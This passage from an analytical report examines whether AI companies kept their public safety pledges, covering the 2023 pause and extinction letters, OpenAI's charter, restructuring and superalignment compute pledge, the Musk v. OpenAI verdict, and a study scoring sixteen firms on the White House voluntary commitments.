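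However, Bender and Narayanan objected mainly to the warnings' effects, and even a sincere warning can work as an advertisement. An investor who hears that a technology could end civilisation may conclude that it could also make a lot of money. They also complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. The Future of Life Institute replied that people can work on both, and in its letter it called for watermarks and liability rules, which would help with present harms. The extinction statement contains no such proposals, though Hendrycks said in the press release that current harms needed attention too.

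### Do they invite rules that keep competitors out?

On the day the extinction statement came out, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the campaign might be connected to AI executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times compared these calls to those of social media companies such as Facebook, which asked for regulation and then got a say when legislators wrote the laws. Large companies can gain from rules that hurt them if the rules hurt smaller rivals more. A compulsory $5 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million.

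The pause itself, by contrast, would have held back the leader, because it applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4 and left everyone else free to work up to that level. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the company Landing AI, called a government-imposed pause "anti-competitive", but it would have restrained OpenAI most, so OpenAI could later accuse Musk of using it to catch up. The institute did not think six months was long enough for anyone to catch up, which, if true, weakens OpenAI's accusation as well.

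The rest of the March letter is more open to the objection, since auditing, certification and liability could all become barriers to small firms. But most of the people who asked for these measures were not the ones who would profit. The executives who signed the extinction statement might well profit from such barriers, but the statement proposes no rule, so nobody can tell from it whether they wanted one that would exclude rivals. To judge that, one has to look at the bills they supported and opposed. This report covers their lobbying on AI laws later.

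### Can executives ask others to stop?

Whittaker's complaint about companies that deny their power to change things seems to apply more strongly to executives who warn of extinction and then go back to work on the technology. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed such a warning but did not stop, which raises the question of whether they meant it.

The usual answer is that a company that stopped alone would lose its place to competitors without much reducing the danger. The Future of Life Institute made this argument on the companies' behalf. It believed that the labs "themselves would like a pause" but felt pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the March letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust one another to observe it.

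A simple game between two firms shows how much this defence can establish. Each firm chooses whether to pause. A worried firm thinks racing ahead alone would still risk disaster, while an unworried firm considers only the profit. The payoffs below are invented.

| Firm and choice | Payoff if the other firm pauses | Payoff if the other firm carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Worried firm pauses | 3 | 0 |
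| Worried firm carries on | 2 | 1 |
| Unworried firm pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Unworried firm carries on | 4 | 1 |

If the other firm carries on, worried and unworried firms both carry on too, because 1 is better than 0. So a firm that builds AI while calling for a common rule is not contradicting itself, but its conduct doesn't show that it is worried, since an unworried firm would do the same. If the other firm pauses, a worried firm prefers to pause too, and needs only assurance that its rival has really stopped. An unworried firm prefers to cheat, and would pause only if the penalty for cheating were greater than 1.

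The defence also has limits that the game leaves out. It justifies staying in a race more easily than joining one. Musk had no place in the race to lose in March 2023, and by founding xAI he added to the pressure on everyone else. At the trial, the judge remarked that "despite these risks" Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He could answer that a more careful competitor makes the race safer, but every new entrant can make that argument, including careless ones. The defence does not excuse a firm for skipping precautions that would barely slow it down, either, such as letting outsiders inspect its models.

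### Telling sincerity from strategy

If the game is roughly right, the most informative evidence would be a firm's response to a joint pause that everyone could verify. Nobody offered the companies such a pause in 2023. The next best evidence would have been a company's promise to stop training larger models if named rivals did the same and let inspectors confirm it. A worried firm would lose nothing by making this promise if its rivals refused, while an unworried firm would risk having to keep it. The extinction statement contained no such promise.

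Private messages can help too, because they aren't written for customers or regulators. OpenAI's court filing quotes an email that Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, sent to Musk during their 2017 dispute over control of the company, copying Altman and Brockman. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that outperforms people at most work). This suggests at least some of the founders took extreme outcomes seriously when they had no product to advertise. The email is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sutskever was also arguing against giving Musk control, and OpenAI chose which emails to quote.

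Even a real slowdown would be hard to recognise. Peter Reiner, who signed the March letter, hoped it would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. He thought they had slowed down, but admitted that nobody could know whether they would otherwise have gone faster.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and will.i.am, who had also signed Conway's call to build. Fortune (2025) reported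 that in a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable. By August 2026 the statement had about 134,000 signatures, compared with about 32,000 for the pause letter.

Altman, Amodei and Musk did not sign the October 2025 superintelligence statement, as Futurism's *Steves Unite* pointed out, although its organisers quoted earlier warnings by Altman and Musk in support of it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted signatures by company that November. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. Nobody at Meta or xAI had signed. The only chief executive counted was Peng Zhang of the Chinese developer z.AI.

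These absences count against the collective-action defence. A prohibition would bind every developer, so a company could support it without offering to fall behind alone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". A company could want a common rule and still reject this one, because the statement does not explain who would enforce the prohibition across borders or how anyone would measure public buy-in, and an executive might fear that it would never end. But Altman and Amodei had signed the 2023 statement, which required nothing of their companies, without asking for any such detail. In July 2026 Amodei and senior researchers at OpenAI and Meta did sign a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Fortune (2026) describes as a request for the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that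 ever becomes necessary.

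## OpenAI's founding mission and its change of corporate form

Unlike the open letters of 2023 and 2024, OpenAI's mission has some legal force, because its founders set up the organisation as a nonprofit in December 2015 and state officials can hold a nonprofit to its charitable purpose. OpenAI changed its structure in 2019 and again in 2025, partly to raise more money, and both times it said that the mission would still come first.

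### A charity that wanted to build AI

OpenAI's founders announced that they would advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They were worried about Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, quotes an email in which Altman said he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop advanced AI first. He proposed a nonprofit whose technology would belong to the world, with "startup-like compensation" for the people working on it.

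In American law a nonprofit corporation has no owners. It may earn money and pay good salaries, but its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose, which in OpenAI's case is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. If they act against that purpose, they exceed the corporation's powers, and a court can undo what they did. Members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce the purpose, even though they are its intended beneficiaries, so the state attorney general does. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it keeps its charitable assets.

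In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter explaining how it would pursue its mission. In it, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". In the most unusual passage, it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

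This pledge is much better than anything in Conway's letter because it has a condition and a rough number, and OpenAI could lose the race by keeping it. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and how close it is, so an executive who wanted to carry on would only have to estimate the rival's chances at 49%.

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 OpenAI post, still cited the Charter's clause on stepping aside to help a leading project as one of the ways OpenAI's structure gave it good incentives. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles without the clause, which Euronews (2026) interpreted as meaning that it would no longer step aside. Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody holds the ring.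 The lure of that power could lead a company to neglect the clause, but Altman's solution is also an argument against it, because OpenAI's help would make the leading project even more powerful. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026, and it still included the clause.

### Some of the benefits of capitalism

By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that the most impressive AI systems needed enormous computing power, and it expected to spend billions of dollars. As a nonprofit it had raised $130.5 million in donations, according to Not for Private Gain. It therefore created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but was subject to safeguards.

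The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements putting the Charter first, even at the expense of their financial stakes. Only a minority of the directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI's 2023 post described the cap as a way to share the benefits and as a safety measure, because a company that can capture value without limit might risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous to get it. The safety reason seems weaker, because until investors come near the cap, they gain from every extra dollar of profit just as ordinary shareholders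 do, and most of them are a long way from a hundredfold return.

In May 2023 Altman told Congress that these arrangements kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. He added another arrangement, under which the nonprofit alone would govern AGI once OpenAI had built it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had rights to its pre-AGI technology but not to AGI.

### The board uses its power

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, who co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, was among the directors who voted him out. The New York Times reported that Altman had complained to her weeks earlier about that paper, which compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

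Sam Altman returned to OpenAI within five days of his dismissal. Microsoft had offered jobs to him and to anyone who followed him, and more than 90% of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to quit. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The two sides still disagree about why employees signed the staff letter. Lawyers for OpenAI (2025), in a letter to California's attorney general, objected to the suggestion that employees had acted to protect their own financial stakes. A former employee who had signed called that objection "a blatant lie" in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article in the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete. The former employee said that people had millions of dollars at stake in an ongoing sale of employees' shares, and that many did not trust Altman but thought the company would not survive unless they signed.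 One anonymous account cannot settle the motives of several hundred people, and wanting the company to survive is consistent with both explanations.

It is also unclear whether the board was defending the mission. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the episode concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The episode does show that legal control of a company is of little use when its staff can leave. The directors had the right to dismiss Altman but no way to keep the staff, without whom the charity could have done little for humanity through the company.

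### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023, four months before the board crisis, OpenAI made a promise specific enough to test. It announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over that period.

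AI companies compete for computing power, so the pledge looked like evidence of commitment, but its wording left OpenAI some leeway. The phrase "secured to date" limited the pledge to a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it owed the team 20, which would be only 2% of the total if that total later grew to 1,000. The announcement also didn't say when the team would get its share. OpenAI could keep the pledge by providing five units a year, or by providing almost nothing for three years and the rest in the fourth.

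The team lasted ten months, until Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had never delivered the 20%. About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although its total use never came close to 20%, and that nobody had explained how to calculate that share.

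Altman replied that Leike was right, and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. In July five senators asked the company whether it would honour the pledge. On 1 August Altman wrote on X that, "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

OpenAI's pledge the previous July was for research on controlling superintelligent AI, while "safety efforts" could include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT, which the company would have to do anyway. But a fifth of all computing resources, if Altman meant current ones, would be more than a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by 2023. He gave no figures that would let anyone check either version.

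On the most literal reading, OpenAI has not broken the promise, since the four years run until July 2027. But the team was the obvious recipient of the computing power, and its leaders could not get the chips they asked for. If a fifth of the computing power went to the same problem by another route, OpenAI could prove it by publishing the numbers.

### What employees were free to say

Outsiders learned about the missing computing power from people inside OpenAI. In the same month, Vox reported that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. For some, that equity was most of their wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and OpenAI released former employees from it.

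On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Several signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and wrote that "we do not believe bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient to change this". OpenAI's governance structure was the most unusual among these companies. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism, to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

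OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. A hotline is useful to a board that wants to know what is going on, but it doesn't help the public find out whether a team received its chips.

### The plan to give up control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would receive shares in the corporation and fund charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

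The open letter Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring. It distinguished building AGI from making sure that it goes well, and quoted OpenAI's president, Brockman, who had once said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". If the charity's purpose is for AGI to go well, the letter argued, control over one of the few organisations likely to build it serves that purpose better than any amount of money for hospitals and schools, so selling control would harm the charity at any price.

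They also explained that the nonprofit's directors owed a duty to its charitable purpose, which an attorney general could enforce, and did not have to make a profit. After the legal change, directors of the public benefit corporation would have to consider shareholders' financial interests, and only shareholders could sue them for failing to balance those interests properly with the mission. Lovely found that no Delaware public benefit corporation had ever been held liable for neglecting its mission.

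In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to accept a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They recalled that OpenAI's leaders had used nonprofit control to recruit them and had told staff that it was essential to the mission. They argued that giving it up would fundamentally violate that mission. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, who had since joined Anthropic, wrote in a statement to the court that Altman had used the Charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic people. Their accounts show how a founding mission can help a company recruit before anyone tests it, since researchers who could have worked elsewhere joined OpenAI because they believed its mission.

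OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain, and that Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked, had also chosen to be a public benefit corporation. The comparison is fair but limited, because Anthropic did not start as a charity and had no charitable control to give up.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI changed its plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control, though the for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation. Critics found the announcement less informative than a remark by SoftBank's finance chief, who told analysts that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's point of view. SoftBank had recently invested $30 billion, with a right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed.

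### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI gave its fullest answer to its critics in a 13-page letter that its lawyers sent to Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, on 15 May 2025. A coalition of more than 50 Californian nonprofits and community groups had petitioned him to intervene. The lawyers said that OpenAI "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. They said the new corporation would follow the nonprofit's mission under the nonprofit's control, as the capped-profit company already did, and that the nonprofit would be able to dismiss the corporation's directors. In place of its old economic interest, the nonprofit would get a substantial shareholding and access to the company's technology and staff.

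The most important argument is about money. The lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of OpenAI's unusual structure. Lovely thinks this contradicts an earlier report that investors had offered more money than OpenAI wanted in a recent round. Both can be true, since some investors can offer too much money while others stay away. But the excess offers do make the need less urgent than the letter suggested.

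If OpenAI really could not raise enough money under its old structure, its critics faced an unattractive choice between a charity with complete control over a laboratory that has fallen behind and one with weaker control over a leading laboratory. The second may do more for humanity. Not for Private Gain would answer that the old structure was meant to make investors accept less, so their dislike of it proves that it was working. Both positions are reasonable, and which is right depends largely on whether the world is safer with OpenAI in the lead.

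The lawyers were less persuasive about their opponents. They mentioned Musk nearly twenty times and suggested that the critics' arguments echoed those of competitors who would profit if OpenAI failed. That is a fair point about Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, but not about a coalition of community groups. The organisers of Not for Private Gain told Lovely that none of their signatories worked for a competitor and that they had taken no money from one. The lawyers also faulted the Californian coalition for saying in April that OpenAI wanted to end the nonprofit's control over its core work, which was the plan at the time.

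In August 2025 more than a hundred people, including Nobel laureates and former employees, published another open letter, organised by a watchdog group called the Midas Project. They asked OpenAI whether the mission would still have legal priority over profit, whether the caps would survive, which directors would receive shares, and whether the company still stood by its promise to assist a rival. They also asked it to publish the agreement that governed the existing company, but did not ask it to abandon the restructuring.

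### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

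The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not sue to stop the recapitalization. California's Rob Bonta signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI the day before it took place. Delaware's Kathy Jennings reviewed the plan for more than a year and issued a "Statement of No Objection", which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) presents as a victory for safety.

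Bonta and Jennings obtained 20 concessions, by the count of Not for Private Gain (2026). The most important, in the group's view, is that the new corporation's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money, when they make decisions about safety and security. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit foundation's board oversees the company's technology and can stop the release of a product (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The foundation appoints and removes the company's directors. Within a year, at least two of the foundation's own directors had to be people who did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI promised Bonta that it would stay in California, and Jennings secured advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

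The table compares the main safeguards before and after.

| Safeguard | Capped-profit company | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission before profit | In every decision | In safety and security decisions; directors balance the two elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's power | Direct control of the company | Appoints and removes directors; its committee can stop a release |
| Investors' returns | Capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Uncapped; the foundation has about 26% |
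| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No longer reserved; Microsoft's licence covers it until 2032 |
| Who can enforce the mission | Attorneys general | Attorneys general, through the foundation and the agreements; shareholders, for the balance between mission and profit |

This is much better than OpenAI's first proposal, which the Not for Private Gain update of November 2025 describes as an ordinary public benefit corporation beside a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety. The critics didn't stop the change of corporate form, but they won some concessions. They could do so only because OpenAI had started as a charity, which gave both attorneys general their only grounds to object.

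The weak point of the mission-only rule is that it is hard to decide when it applies. Hardly any choice at an AI company is purely about safety. Whether to launch a model in March or test it until June, for example, affects both safety and revenue. A director who wants to consider revenue can call the launch date a commercial decision, and outsiders will not hear how the other directors respond.

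Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer, because he saw no sign that it had ever made the company follow its values. Public Citizen had already argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. The nonprofit did try to impose something on the company that month, but its failure hardly helps OpenAI's case. The overlap between the two boards adds to the doubt, because at the start nearly all the foundation's directors were also directors of the company and would have had to remove themselves to dismiss its board.

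### What the caps were worth

The foundation gave up its claim to everything above the profit caps in exchange for shares. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes.

Suppose the caps entitled investors and employees to $1 trillion in total, an invented figure because OpenAI did not publish the real one. The nonprofit would have received nothing from the first trillion and everything beyond it under the old arrangement, whereas it now gets 26% of everything, if its share stays the same.

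| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | $200 billion | $312 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The foundation does equally well under the two arrangements when the total is 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times the caps, and does better with shares when the total is lower. Even if OpenAI becomes one of the most successful companies in history, the exchange may well have benefited the foundation.

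The founders designed the caps on investors' returns for a future in which AGI made OpenAI enormously valuable. Altman said in 2020 that AGI might let OpenAI "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". If that happens, the foundation will have given most of the value away. It would get part of it back through a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

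The October 2025 deal also changed Microsoft's terms. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's rights to models and products run until 2032 and include models built after AGI, although Altman had told Congress that the nonprofit alone would govern such technology.

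### The word "safely"

American nonprofits describe their mission every year in a public tax filing. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the software developer Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's versions edit by edit. The 2016 version repeated the founding announcement and added that OpenAI wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. OpenAI had removed that addition by 2018. In the filings for 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", still unconstrained by a need for financial return. The filing for 2024 states the mission in one sentence, as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

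*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connected the loss of "safely" with the restructuring. The edit is weaker evidence for this than the headline suggests, despite the timing, because the one-sentence version is nearly word for word the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter and its articles of incorporation. An attorney general enforces the articles, and OpenAI may only have made the tax form match them. The removal of the phrase about financial return is more interesting. OpenAI had owed its investors returns since 2019, so the phrase had been out of date in its tax filings for several years.

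### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He filed a lawsuit just before Conway's letter appeared, withdrew it, and filed a new one in federal court in August 2024. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust, by using gifts for a purpose other than the one they were given for, and of enriching themselves unjustly. He accused Microsoft of helping them. The Daily Journal reported that his lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos.

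OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations had been unconditional, and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They could also point out that in early 2018 Musk had proposed to take control of OpenAI himself, through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

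The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without resolving any of this. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Under a statute of limitations, the time allowed for suing generally starts when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the harm. Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years over unjust enrichment. Because he sued in August 2024, he could not rely on harm he should have known about before August 2021 for the first claim or August 2022 for the second. For the claim against Microsoft, which he added later, the cut-off was November 2021.

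The jury was advisory, because judges decide claims of this kind, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict at once. According to Fortune (2026), she said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

So the court did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and the verdict does not prove either side's account of the dispute. The verdict form required jurors to stop once they found that a claim had been filed too late, and The Decoder (2026) confirms that they never reached the allegations. Musk called the result a technicality and continued to assert that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. OpenAI's lawyer, Bill Savitt, described the suit as an after-the-fact contrivance and an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

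Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, but according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a review of the case written after 10 August, he had not filed a notice of appeal. His antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending, so the May ruling is not yet a final judgment and he cannot ordinarily appeal it. On 19 May he asked the judge to make the ruling final early, but the same review reports that she had not done so. She had expressed doubts about the antitrust claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, and on 1 July she appointed another federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate all the remaining claims (MLex, 2026). Some reports in the summer of 2026 mentioned an appeal to the Ninth Circuit by Musk's company xAI, but that appeal concerns a separate case about trade secrets.

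Even a successful appeal might only reopen the question of dates. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that private individuals are poor enforcers of a nonprofit's purpose. Musk, a donor with a large fortune and a grudge, had about as much capacity to sue as any individual will ever have, and he could not get a ruling on the mission. That leaves enforcement to the attorneys general. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", and Bonta has said that he will keep a close eye on OpenAI. They now have signed commitments to enforce, which are much easier to argue about in court than a mission to benefit all humanity.

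### Going public

The verdict removed an obstacle to a stock market listing. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, three months after investors had valued it at $852 billion. It warned that "it may be a while" (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). In September Altman said that the listing had moved to 2027 and called the present an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Brockman told a conference on 4 November that OpenAI would probably be ready to list in 2027 (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*).

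A stock market listing would bring in many more shareholders who invest to make money. It would also make it easier to sue over the mission. Under Delaware law, shareholders who want to challenge how a public benefit corporation balances profit and purpose must together own at least 2% of its shares, which is about $17 billion worth at a valuation of $852 billion. Once the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. A group of former employees could probably meet that threshold, but so could a hedge fund that thinks OpenAI spends too much on its mission.

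## Commitments made to governments in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, less than two months after the extinction statement, seven AI companies agreed with the Biden administration on eight voluntary commitments. These were far more detailed than any open letter, but no official could enforce them the way an attorney general can enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including all seven, made further commitments at a summit in Seoul. The following year, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

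### The eight White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to:

1. Red-team their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses, using both staff and outsiders. The risks to look for include help with biological weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself.
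2. Share information about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who has them can run the model without the company's safeguards.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses, for instance by paying bounties.
5. Help users tell whether audio or images come from AI, for example with watermarks.
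6. Report publicly what their models can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and threats to privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these commitments are easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can look for a bounty programme on a company's website, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a company has prioritised research on bias.

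The July version also applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that included GPT-4, so it did not cover a company's next model if that model was slightly worse than GPT-4. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The Biden administration said it would keep reminding them of their responsibilities until then. After it left office in January 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments, so they outlasted the officials the companies had most wanted to satisfy. In September 2026, Trump obtained his own voluntary accord, which this report covers later.

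### Scoring sixteen companies

The White House had set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out from public documents. They used the original wording to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four questions about whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They judged 16 companies on every indicator, making 480 judgements in total.

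Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored every indicator for every company, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people who each answered yes about half the time would agree on roughly half the questions by chance, so 75.6% is about midway between chance and perfect agreement, though the paper calls it substantial. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. If two careful readers of the same documents often disagree about whether a company has kept a commitment, the company has plenty of room to interpret that commitment generously.

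The average score was 52%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off date, came last with 13%. (Versions of the paper differ slightly, and some give the average as 53% or 54%. The published abstract has 52%.)

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17%. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces, since a company has to tell potential customers what its model can do. OpenAI got no credit for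 reporting limitations.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found the opposite for the Business Roundtable, whose earliest signatories had worse records than their peers. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. They suspect the commitments suited the earlier signatories' businesses better.

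The six highest scorers were all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical guidance partly to help companies keep commitments like these. The July group consisted of these six companies and Inflection, which scored only 37%. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of signing early from the effects of belonging to the Forum or being a large developer with many staff to write documents.

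### What the scores cannot show

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only the sixth commitment required the companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well but not disclose how, because the details could help attackers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that because at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, others could probably disclose more.

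High marks can also mislead. The average score on watermarking was 92%, mainly because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. Four of the 30 indicators concern watermarking, so such a company could earn 13% overall, the same as Apple's total score, without doing anything. Apple did make such models and scored zero on watermarking. All sixteen companies also got a point for having an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, whether or not they shared anything about risks there.

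When a commitment was vaguely worded, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. This is a reasonable way to apply a vague promise consistently, but it doesn't measure whether children are safer.

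The scores also favour companies that publish a lot. Seven indicators concern public reporting and only three concern the security of model weights. A thorough report on a model can therefore add 23 percentage points to a company's score, while excellent security adds at most 10. Raghunandan and Rajgopal had the same worry about ESG ratings.

The study does not show that signing changed what companies did, because it has no comparison group of companies that refused to sign and no scores from before July 2023. OpenAI had already published a report on its testing of GPT-4 in March 2023, so it may have earned some of its 83% for things it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about a commitment six months after making it, partly so that outsiders can see whether they changed anything.

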